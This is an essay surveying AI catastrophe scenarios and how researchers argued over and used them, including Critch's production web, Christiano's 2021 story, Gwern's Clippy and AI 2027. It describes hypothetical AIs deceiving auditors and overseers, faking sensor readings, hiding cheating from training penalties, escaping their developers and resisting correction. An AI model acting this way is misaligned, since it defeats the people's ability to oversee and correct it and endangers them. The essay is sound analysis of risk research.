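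So the long list supports its conclusion less than it seems to, and most of the disagreement is over one judgement about institutions. Two readers also found premises missing from the list. One asked why it left out warning shots, early accidents that might provoke a huge effort to avert disaster; Soares had dismissed these as wishful thinking. The other, who writes as titotal, was concerned that Soares treated an early rogue AI's defeat of humanity as nearly certain without even stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero needed about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes this point disjunctive too, listing several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which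 would be enough for AI to outperform people quickly.

None of this describes how the AI wins, and many readers noticed. A participant in *All AGI safety questions welcome*, a forum thread for beginners, found it remarkable how little the most worried people said about concrete mechanisms. In 2025 another critic described how the conversation usually goes. Someone asks how exactly a superintelligence would kill everyone and is told that the method doesn't matter. Somebody else suggests nanobots, a sceptic explains why nanobots are implausible, and the sceptic is told they have missed the point. The critic thought the method does matter, because some ways of killing everyone are easier than others, and people who know which ones are easiest can try to block them.

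A disjunctive argument needs some examples. Its strength depends on there being many routes, and a sceptic who has never seen one described in full has little reason to believe that many exist. The routes also have to fail independently. If twenty stories all need the AI to copy itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed, a defence that prevents this stops all twenty.

### The chess analogy

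The usual reason for refusing to say how an AI would win is an analogy with chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Nobody playing against Stockfish can predict its moves, since that would take someone at least as good as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. A person can therefore be confident of the result without being able to list the moves, so asking for the moves is beside the point.

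In an ordinary game this is correct, but in an ordinary game both sides start with the same pieces. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested what happens when they don't. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 on the Elo scale, which converts the gap *d* between two players' ratings into an expected score for the weaker one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Stockfish was rated 3549, so he could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million. He then took pieces away from it, which chess players call giving odds.

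| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game he tried |
| A rook | Won about 2% |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| A queen | Won about 90% |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Exchanging all the knights and bishops took the material from 39 points against 30 to 27 against 18, which increased his relative advantage and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. He pointed out that the argument from superior intelligence would have implied that he'd lose these games too. He didn't claim to know what advantage would be equivalent to an extra queen in a conflict with an AI. Secrecy, new technology and the chance to turn people against each other would all favour the cleverer side. But an AI that people discover early might face every army in the world while still depending on humans for its electricity.

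Critics replied that he had picked the wrong opponent. Stockfish assumes that the other player will answer perfectly, so when it starts far behind it doesn't set traps that would catch an amateur. Other programs have since learned to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a match that November in which one such program started without a rook against club players and masters with an average rating of 2166. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and were playing for prize money. The program moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, and nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%. In blitz, a person with an extra queen now needs to be close to the strength of an international master to break even against it. This is partly because people play much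 worse in fast games, but titotal's 90% was clearly due in part to Stockfish.

So the size of a safe advantage depends on what the stronger side has trained for, and it has been shrinking. Some advantage is still big enough, since nobody would bet on a bare king. Chess supports confidence about the winner only if we know what each side starts with, and with AI, people disagree about that. A failure story has to specify what the AI starts with. Ballast runs the grids of nineteen countries that have no dispatchers left, and readers can argue about whether it would ever get that far. One of titotal's commenters objected that a clever AI would stay hidden until it was sure of winning. That may be right, but a story would have to show that step too.

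The moves may be easier to understand than the analogy implies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that experts understand most of the moves of AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program, well enough to say why each was a serious option. So someone who can't foresee the winning move may still be able to list a few good ones.

### Explaining a disaster that hasn't happened

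Psychologists have studied a simpler version of what failure-story writers do. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) used the term "prospective hindsight" for imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. People in their experiments gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain than when they took it as only possible. Setting the event in the past rather than the future made little difference. The experiments didn't test whether the reasons were correct, although management writers often cite the study as proof that the exercise makes people 30% better at finding the correct reasons for an outcome.

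The psychologist Gary Klein based the premortem on this idea. Before a project starts, the team assumes that it has failed, and everybody writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and found that it reduced people's confidence the most. That is an improvement only if they were too confident before. Both results suggest that starting from a definite catastrophe will produce more material than asking whether one might occur. This is some support for writing stories, though neither result shows that the material is accurate.

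Christiano did a small premortem on himself in 2021. A questioner asked him to imagine that a hundred years later his research had clearly made the long-term future worse, and to explain how. He readily gave several answers, such as that he had crowded out better researchers or persuaded people of things that turned out to be false. But he then remarked that the chance of his work making no difference, which the question had not covered, was usually much more important than the chance of its doing harm.

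Describing an event in parts also makes it seem more likely, an effect called unpacking. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Students who judged natural causes as a single category said 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

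This casts doubt on the sum of twenty stories. Adding up separate possibilities is mathematically correct, but people who do it in their heads tend to get too large a total. If detail inflates each estimate as much as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul, a story that someone puts at 1% should be about 0.3%, and twenty of them add up to 6% rather than 20%. But unpacking can also correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought of the parts, as Tarleton argued about Poland. We can't tell from the experiments which of these is happening with AI, because no one knows the true probability.

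### What writers and readers can do about it

Some of the error is easy to remove. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 11% made this mistake when the researchers instead asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and had the students first estimate how many were over 55. A reader can treat a failure story the same way by imagining 100 futures in which companies build AI this capable. They can estimate in how many a program runs a continent's grid with no human backup, and then in how many of those it also resists replacement, which can't be higher than the first number.

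Writers could help by saying which details they are claiming. The Ballast story depends on operators being unable to run the grid by hand, but not on Rotterdam. Writers could also mark the steps they doubt, which Kokotajlo didn't do in his main text. That would partly address the worry in Christiano's third guess, since being wrong about a step is less embarrassing if the writer has already labelled it a placeholder.

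Making a story vaguer can make it less useful. A forecast that inflation will be between 3% and 12% is more likely to be right than one of 6% to 9%, but Tversky and Kahneman observed that the narrower forecast may be more useful to the listener. They thought a good hypothesis has to risk refutation, though it loses its value if refutation is nearly certain. A failure story should therefore be precise about the steps an expert could check and leave the rest open.

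When an expert finds a broken step, the author and reader should both ask whether another step could replace it. For example, a scheduling program might be unable to copy itself onto substation computers but able to keep its control through the vendor's update servers. One replacement weakens the story only slightly. If the author needs a new one every time an expert checks the story, the route to failure probably doesn't exist.

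## What did researchers do with the stories once they were written?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, built replaceable steps into his story from the start. In spring 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells one catastrophe several times with different people and machines carrying out the steps. ("Multipolar" describes a future in which many AI systems or countries hold power and none is in charge.) The post reminded Christiano of a story he had written a few months earlier, which he published that April. The two stories are similar enough to compare, and Critch and Christiano argued in public about what goes wrong in them, so they are a fair test of what a story can do for researchers.

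### Two stories from spring 2021

Critch's first version begins with an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies sell software built on it to advise managers, and managers soon let the software run their staff. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, trade more and more with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. It can run without outside input, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

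The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they relied on. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The machines gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

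In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and the others relax their rules or lose importance. Governments could stop the web only by fighting a civil war against it and everyone who depends on it. In the fastest version, it takes a little over a year before factories build other factories, each in about six hours.

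Critch argued that the ending stays the same through all these changes because every version contains the same competitive pressure to produce. He called such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the production web. Critch wanted AI systems that strongly prefer human survival, but also weaker competition and better ways for companies to cooperate. He left the question of how weak the competition would have to be for later research.

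The variations show which details the ending doesn't depend on, but one author chose all of them. One reader noticed that nearly every version assumes a large part of the economy will make whatever change is most efficient. But real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins with a similar boom, in which AI runs factories, designs weapons and invests money. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment by examining it, so they judge by results. In one early accident, a financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine.

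Developers fix each of these problems by penalising an AI if anyone later discovers a fraud, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors. The AIs learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as trouble, and this works for years. When drones begin to kidnap and extort people, new rules make somebody liable for every attack. The attacks stop, though nobody understands how the rules work.

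People lose control gradually. At first they can still shut everything down, but a country that does so alone would fall behind militarily. Later they can't tell real warnings from false ones, because an auditor trained to be sceptical always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate. Eventually the machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training data with pictures of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

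In Christiano's story, more cameras would not have helped, because the machines that design new sensors can only be directed at things people already know how to measure. People would have had to think of the next problem themselves, and they were too slow. Christiano later listed other ways to avoid this outcome: a method of building aligned AI, a deal made in time, wiser people in charge of institutions, or a strong and competent world government. Slower progress would also help. He guessed that it would take 3 to 30 years to go from a slightly strange world to the end, and he set his story near the low end of that range.

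### Were the machines misaligned?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that his story described ordinary misalignment. She argued that the management software didn't do what its owners wanted, so she couldn't see why anyone needed a new kind of research. Critch asked her to point to a particular decision that showed the misalignment.

Christiano replied that the story described hardly any decisions, and asked for some. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI was trying to benefit shareholders, and why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. He also asked why, when food and oxygen ran short, the chief executive would put less effort into securing them than into building factories.

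Critch then added a part of the story he had left out. At first the automated executive meets with the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to do without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch therefore saw the central failure as a failure to bargain.

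He also objected to treating alignment as something a system simply has or lacks. A system that is 99.99% reliable sounds aligned, but over a million independent decisions

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

so it is practically certain to go wrong somewhere. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he didn't think this was a borderline case. An AI that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants was his standard example of misalignment. If it does good things only when someone can check, and knows that its other actions will lead to people's deaths, better alignment research is the obvious remedy.

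They also disagreed about how much competition punishes anyone who cares about people. Christiano gave an example in which most investors save 99% of their income and he saves 95%, spending the rest on things he values. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of it would have fallen by only about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is smaller still:

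10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

He would keep more than two-thirds of his original share. Critch replied that small advantages add up and that companies with better values would copy the ruthless ones to keep pace. Christiano asked what made the ruthless ones better at gaining influence. He also wanted an example of how American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate more successfully than their governments could. A firm that gave its methods to foreign rivals would normally do worse.

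Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that governments would do nothing. He argued that the United States, its allies and China produced a large part of the world's output and already regulated companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI.

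Another commenter tried to defend the idea with a new story, based on a short story in Critch's post about two countries whose systems retaliate automatically. In the new version, both countries' AIs sincerely try to help but are bad at bargaining. They persuade their leaders to make hair-trigger threats, which lead to a war nobody wanted. Shulman didn't believe that leaders would hand nuclear weapons to an AI so poor at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might trust it because it had done well at other things. By then the dispute was about how governments choose military advisers, a subject historians and officials know something about.

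Critch asked Christiano which machines in the April story were misaligned, and Christiano said all of them were. The Ponzi adviser knew its client would be angry in a few months. The warning systems could have explained the danger honestly but didn't. The machines that built the sensors deliberately left security holes in them. His story has no machine that tries to help people and fails only because of how the other machines behave.

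In their exchange, Critch and Christiano settled a few questions, though fewer than either would have liked. Critch agreed to call the companies in his story misaligned, though he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned". He said the underlying problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about what an additional researcher should work on. Critch favoured technical work on bargaining between AI systems, while Christiano expected more from work on alignment or on cooperation among people. They gave up on working out how better alignment would affect when companies release AI, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence.

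Critch's story described currencies, antitrust law and house-building in detail, but Christiano needed to know about a conversation between an executive and its board. Once Critch described that conversation, he and Christiano could say where they disagreed. They might also have found the disagreement by debating coordination and alignment in general, but the story let Christiano ask who decided what in a specific situation.

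### What researchers believed before the stories

In June 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett published a survey of people who worked on AI safety and governance. They had written to 135 researchers, at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy or working independently, and 75 replied (56%). They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to say how likely each of these explanations was:

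- A single hostile AI quickly became capable of dominating the world.
- Many AIs had learned to seek influence, and they failed catastrophically once they were capable enough (the second part of "What failure looks like").
- AIs pursued goals that were easy to measure, and people permanently lost influence over the future (the first part).
- Developments in AI led to a devastating war between people, or made one much worse.
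- Somebody misused AI deliberately.
- Something else happened.

The median answer for each of the first five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) Individual answers were far apart, so the similar medians don't mean respondents agreed that everything was about equally likely. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to each of at least three options, and for every option, at least one respondent gave 70% or more.

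The average distance from the mean answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. For comparison, suppose the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different explanation. For any option, a sixth of them would answer 100% and the rest 0%, so the average distance from the mean would be

(1/6) × (5/6) + (5/6) × (1/6) ≈ 0.28

or 28 points. The real figures are about a third to two-thirds of that. The researchers weren't confident in their answers either. On a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median was 2.

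Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported some results from a fuller, unpublished version. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, but answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about alignment.

The survey can't show whether Critch's and Christiano's 2021 stories changed anyone's mind, because the researchers answered it in August 2020. Earlier stories may have done so. Of the respondents, 69% thought the scenario of a single hostile AI was less likely than they had when they entered the field, and most of the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. But critics such as Garfinkel were attacking the old scenario during the same period, and their arguments could also explain the change.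 Some respondents may also have thought the old scenario as plausible as ever, but expected another catastrophe to happen first.

The high figure for "something else" was a better reason to write more stories. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett recommended developing them, and cited the warm reception of Critch's and Christiano's stories as a sign that this was worthwhile. They admitted that disagreement had persisted despite earlier attempts at clarification, which could also mean that progress is difficult.

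### Filling gaps and sorting

Clarke had already spent about 70 hours on a single story. In the first part of "What failure looks like", AI doesn't kill everyone, so the result is a permanent catastrophe only if people can never correct it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why they couldn't, and found five possible reasons:

1. Companies and governments that refuse to use the AI lose out to those that use it.
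2. Powerful people profit from it and block regulation.
3. Life seems to be improving on every measure, so people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.
4. Society comes to depend on the AI and can't function without it.
5. The AI itself resists correction.

Clarke looked for historical examples of these. The first three have all made climate change worse. In New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns because other chiefs had them. Trade with the British made people better off at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Shah thought the New Zealand case fit surprisingly well. He thought dependence on the AI and resistance by it explained most of the danger.

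Shah also disputed two of Clarke's examples. Clarke had used biased policing algorithms to illustrate bad short-term incentives, and Shah wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, choose more crime, higher costs and human bias over the algorithms. Clarke had also said AI systems are hard to interpret, and Shah answered that a program is easier to inspect than a human brain. Clarke accepted the first point and partly accepted the second, explaining that the argument had assumed an AI replacing a whole institution. These corrections were small, but Shah could make them because Clarke had added specific reasons why people couldn't turn back, which the original story had not explained.

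In September 2021 Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios in which AI takes over. They had found it hard to tell how the stories differed, and decided that three properties could distinguish most of them.

| Scenario | Speed | How many AIs take over | What goes wrong in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner failure |
| Critch's fast version | Fast | Many | Outer failure |
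| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer failure |
| Christiano's April 2021 story | Slow | Many | Outer failure |
| Critch's production web | Slow | Many | Outer failure |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner failure |
| One AI pulls ahead during a slow takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner failure |

Three of the rows have identical entries. Clarke and Martin distinguished them by imagining that each AI sees the world through a window made of the feedback and measurements its developers use. In the first part of "What failure looks like", the window is wide, so the AI can't easily do something terrible without it showing there. In Christiano's April story, the window is narrower and easier to fake. In the production web, the window shows little except output.

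Researchers compared the stories and predicted that a narrower window should bring the point of no return sooner, because an AI needs less skill to deceive the people watching. Christiano's April story should also have more early accidents than the first part of "What failure looks like", because the AI would fail to recognize more kinds of trouble as things to avoid. They gave people about an even chance of surviving without power in the wide-window story, and a much lower chance in the April story. These comparisons required more than one story, and the odds are still guesses about fiction.

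In the table, Clarke and Martin also side with Christiano in his argument with Critch, putting the production web under outer failure as he did.

### The review that was meant to choose projects

In November 2022, DeepMind's AI safety team made the most practical attempt to use the stories. The stated aim of *Clarifying AI X-risk* was to help researchers generate and prioritise projects. The team reviewed ten threat models and sorted them by technical cause and by route to catastrophe.

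One cause was specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training. The team counted feedback as good only if it rewarded exactly what a competent and well-meaning AI would do. They acknowledged that this definition is awkward, because one bad reward among millions would put a failure in this category even if it made no difference. The other cause was goal misgeneralisation, in which the AI remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal nobody intended. Catastrophe could come from an AI that seeks power, or from interconnected systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

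Five of the ten models combined both causes with an AI that seeks power. The team took this as a sign that alignment researchers agreed more than their arguments suggested, though they still disagreed about how hard the problem was and what would solve it. Critch's story and the first part of "What failure looks like" were the only two about interacting systems, and both involved specification gaming. The sorting also showed that nobody had written a story in which this kind of failure arises from goal misgeneralisation, and the team said it would like to see one.

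*Threat Model Literature Review* gives the team's opinion of each model as a source of research ideas. The team rated Critch's model well for plausibility because fossil fuel companies already behave somewhat like the production web. They listed as its weakness that solving alignment for single systems might remove the danger, an objection Kosoy, Christiano and Shulman had already raised. The second part of "What failure looks like" didn't say which systems people had automated or how they went wrong, so the team couldn't judge how likely the chain of failures was. They also asked why nobody in that story had kept humans in charge of military decisions.

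The team didn't always rate a story higher for having more detail. It praised a long account by Ajeya Cotra for being clear about its assumptions and about how an AI would learn to deceive, but thought some of its details didn't matter, such as a company releasing huge numbers of copies of its AI at once when it could release them in stages. It liked Ngo's account because it described a particular kind of neural network, which made experiments easier to design. Carlsmith's report didn't describe how anyone would build the AI, which made it hard to turn into research questions. The team most valued details about training, and Critch's and Christiano's 2021 stories contain little about that. Christiano's April story has no entry in the review.

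The team then wrote a threat model that all its members could accept, using the two halves that Shah had proposed. In this threat model, developers scale up an AI trained on huge amounts of data and adjust it with human feedback. The AI learns to plan towards goals they didn't intend, hides this from them, and seeks power, while important people fail to understand the warnings. The team kept the account short because more detail would make it more likely to be wrong and might distract from the main points.

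### Looking for a project that changed

Neither of the two DeepMind posts names a project that the team started or dropped because of the review. A researcher who still endorsed the categories later commented on DeepMind's post that they used them in introductory talks and often sent people to the post. The researcher was still unsure how likely the deception step was in language models. So the categories remained useful for explaining the risk, though that was not the stated aim.

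Other signs of influence on research are weaker. A 2025 update on MONA, a DeepMind training method meant to stop an AI from learning long schemes to game its rewards, links to the review. MONA deals with specification gaming, one of the two causes the review identifies, but many researchers had already worried about that for years. DeepMind's more recent plan for technical safety work lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Critch's story belongs mostly under structural risks, which come from the way many people and systems interact, so most of his concern falls outside the plan's focus.

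Critch himself may be the clearest case of someone acting on his story. His October 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which explains his move into health technology, links back to it. But he held the underlying view before he wrote the story. In 2020 he argued for more research on interactions among many AIs and people, and he later wrote the production web story partly because that argument had included no concrete extinction scenarios.

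Christiano's April story ends with machines faking what the sensors show, and the Alignment Research Center's puzzle about the diamond in the vault, published that December, isolates the same failure. This is the closest match between a story and a research programme. However, the story assumes an AI design from his earlier work, so the research probably shaped the story more than the reverse.

Other people used the stories for teaching. One alignment mentor said that everyone he had mentored had studied Critch's post, even though he found most AI risk scenarios unconvincing. Another reader replied that the post was well written but drew attention away from the bigger problem, AI systems with goals of their own. Shah did report changing his mind. He had come to think that it didn't matter much whether alignment or cooperation was the better field for the next researcher, and that people should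 mostly follow their interests. He credited his conversations with Critch and didn't mention the story.

AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* collects claims from many sources in a spreadsheet that others can sort. The sources include two earlier efforts to sort the stories, Clarke and Martin's comparison and the DeepMind review.

### The stories in 2026

People still cite both stories. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post from March 2026, links to Critch's. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely when it may be misaligned, has linked to Christiano's 2021 story when discussing the behaviour of real systems. It did so in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April and in a July podcast episode about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

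A link doesn't show how much an argument depends on the story it links to. The early part of Christiano's story has become easier to compare with events. By 2026 Christiano thought the evidence had made one step look more likely, in which developers penalise cheating and the machines learn to hide it. Nobody can yet compare events with the later part, in which this kind of training works for years and then fails everywhere.

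### Putting numbers on scenarios

Outside the forums, professional risk assessors also begin with scenarios, but they attach an estimate to each step. Among the threat models, Carlsmith's report is the most similar to this approach. He split his argument into six claims and multiplied their conditional probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He thought the true figure was somewhat higher, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that violated his assumptions. *Threat Model Literature Review* raised the further problem that people rarely give any claim a probability close to 100%. Someone who is sure of all six but cautiously writes 90% for each ends up with only about 53%.

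In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for linking scenarios to numerical estimates, borrowing from industries that have long had to manage serious hazards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and to base their risk models on them. Loss of control over AI is one of the risks they must consider.

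This work seems to have developed mostly apart from the forum stories. Both rest on the idea that a risk is easier to examine once someone has described how the harm would happen, but engineers held that idea long before 2019. The forum writers had spent more time on loss of control, which has few past cases to count. A company estimating the risk of a cyberattack can start from records of earlier attacks. It would have to start from something like Critch's comment to estimate the risk of a board telling its automated executive to stop checking in.

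## Did the stories give outsiders a picture they could grasp?

Advocates put less emphasis on the promise that stories would help outsiders than on the other two. Christiano mentioned it in brackets in 2021, while explaining why people had written so few stories. He called a story "a bit of a public good" because sceptics might find it useful too. AI Impacts didn't include it among the five purposes of its vignettes project. Dakara and Pfau did include it in their definition of the genre, which they last revised at the end of 2024.

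Outsiders need different things. A machine-learning researcher knows how companies train AI and wants a mechanism that fits that process. A politician has to decide whether to act, usually without much technical knowledge. Most other people are busy with jobs and children, and may never have wondered how a program could kill anyone.

### Written for people who already worried

Critch said at the top of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that he was writing for researchers and institutions that already thought about existential risk from AI, especially AI researchers. The first story comes after a table of "unipolar" and "multipolar" take-offs and an optional definition of an agent that relies on "cartesian boundaries". The second story is an edited copy of the first, with the deleted words struck through and the new ones in bold. This lets a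 researcher see exactly what Critch changed, but someone who just wants to know what happens will struggle to follow the story.

Christiano called *Another (outer) alignment failure story* informal, said he hadn't meant it to be particularly great, and warned that inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in it. That warning doesn't help a reader who has never heard of inner alignment.

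Neither author reached the general public, but neither was writing for it. Their vocabulary was also unfamiliar to many people who build AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on, and most takeover stories depend on it. A third of those surveyed knew no more than the name of the alignment problem.

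Respondents who didn't know these ideas also tended to worry less, and Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak, at −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about alignment.

### Clippy and the call centre

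In 2022 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story with a much stronger plot. Its headings are "1 Second", "1 Minute", "1 Hour" and so on. A researcher starts a routine experiment to satisfy a reviewer and goes out to the bars of San Francisco. While he sleeps, the program comes across an old text about an evil AI named Clippy, notices that its own situation matches Clippy's, and breaks out through a badly written website. By the weekend it has robbed a cryptocurrency and is using a synthetic face to make small talk on video calls with people who sell computing power. These scenes are easy to picture, as is the one in which the researcher wakes in the night feeling that he has forgotten something.

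The rest is harder to follow. Gwern wanted to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", which only works if readers already know the field. The turning point, when the program first understands that it is an agent in a world, is described in terms of phase transitions, MLP layers and zero training loss. One reader on the Alignment Forum took the technical references seriously and still couldn't tell what they were supposed to mean together.

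In another reader's plain summary of Gwern's story, a neural network becomes sentient by luck, suspects that it is Clippy, spreads through the internet, kills everyone with nanomachines and starts covering the world in computers. Told that way, the story sounds like a typical film about killer robots. Only the machine-learning detail sets it apart from such films, and an outsider can't judge that detail.

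Holden Karnofsky tried the opposite approach in early 2023, in a story about how companies could stumble into an AI catastrophe. He told readers that the story was meant to help them visualise possibilities and that his arguments were in other essays. He wrote that he had made it concrete on purpose, so the details were very unlikely to match the future.

Karnofsky's AIs start out in customer service. Whenever they misbehave, their developers train them to stop, and the incidents become rarer. Nobody can tell whether the AIs have become honest or only careful. Karnofsky explained this problem using two examples: Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean while cycling was cracking down on drugs, and King Lear, who found out what two of his daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom. Much of the story is an argument between two colleagues, one who wants to slow down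 and one who worries about competitors.

A reader needs no technical knowledge to follow this story, so it is easier to understand than Gwern's. But it calls the colleagues A and B and gives no company, city or year, so it leaves the reader with less to remember.

Neither piece met the demand. In November 2024 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they were sympathetic to the case for AI risk but struggled to picture a catastrophe, and that their colleagues, friends and family had the same trouble. They asked for examples of about 500 words, vivid enough for a newspaper. The AI in them should be fairly limited, so that people who doubted AGI would keep reading. Each example had to explain:

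- what the AI was for, and why people thought it was worth releasing;
- how it was misaligned;
- how exactly it hurt people, and why nobody could stop it once they knew;
- why thoughtful designers had failed to see the problem coming.

The poster liked the existing introductions from 80,000 Hours, Vox, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, but didn't think their examples were short, tangible or compelling enough for a general audience. The post appeared more than five years after "What failure looks like", on a forum whose members had been reading about AI risk all that time. Someone suggested Gwern's story but admitted it was probably too long.

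One respondent said the request was a mistake because most of the ways AI could end humanity wouldn't make an intelligible story. They quoted Bostrom on "good-story bias", the tendency to judge scenarios by their resemblance to films, when hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out. On this view, the examples that outsiders grasp most easily will be a poor sample of the real danger, which is a good reason not to plan research around them. This matters less for someone who can't yet imagine any route to catastrophe and would be helped by seeing one.

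### A million visitors

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, continues past the point where *What 2026 looks like* stopped. It was the first story of this kind to reach a mass audience. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and video versions drew millions of views. The team wrote it to hold readers' attention. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the forecasters' material in a livelier style, and the website has a panel of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls.

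The video that 80,000 Hours made from the scenario shows how much help a general audience still needs. The presenter interrupts the story to explain accelerating growth, using the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. When the AI turns against its developers, he concedes that this may seem to have come out of nowhere and stops again to explain misalignment. He compares one version of the AI to an eager character from the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, and a later one to a company that cuts corners because it was told to maximise profit. The story could show viewers what the AI did, but the video used ordinary explanation to help them understand why an AI would do it, which is the step alignment researchers care most about.

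The same video includes a clip of JD Vance, the US vice-president, telling an interviewer that he was worried about "this stuff" and had read the paper. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, also took notice, according to the video. Few forum posts reach such prominent readers. But Vance didn't say that the scenario had caused his worry, and someone can read a scenario without changing a policy because of it.

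Advocates of such stories often cite Ronald Reagan, who is said to have changed his mind about cyberattacks after seeing *WarGames* and about nuclear war after seeing *The Day After*. His example inspired a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field. If the account is true, one powerful viewer can matter more than many ordinary ones, so audience figures are a poor guide to a story's political effect.

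The format also put people off. Collier, interviewing Kokotajlo in 2026, called the presentation "very controversial". She said many readers felt they were reading science fiction, as she had in places, and asked why they should trust it. Kokotajlo answered that a scenario complements ordinary forecasting and doesn't replace it. He added that people who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff could clear up some of their confusion if each pointed to a story that resembles the future they expect.

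This is a good reason for two forecasters to exchange stories, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether to believe one. Readers who know the field can check a scenario against what they know about training runs and chips, but other readers mostly have to decide whether they trust the author.

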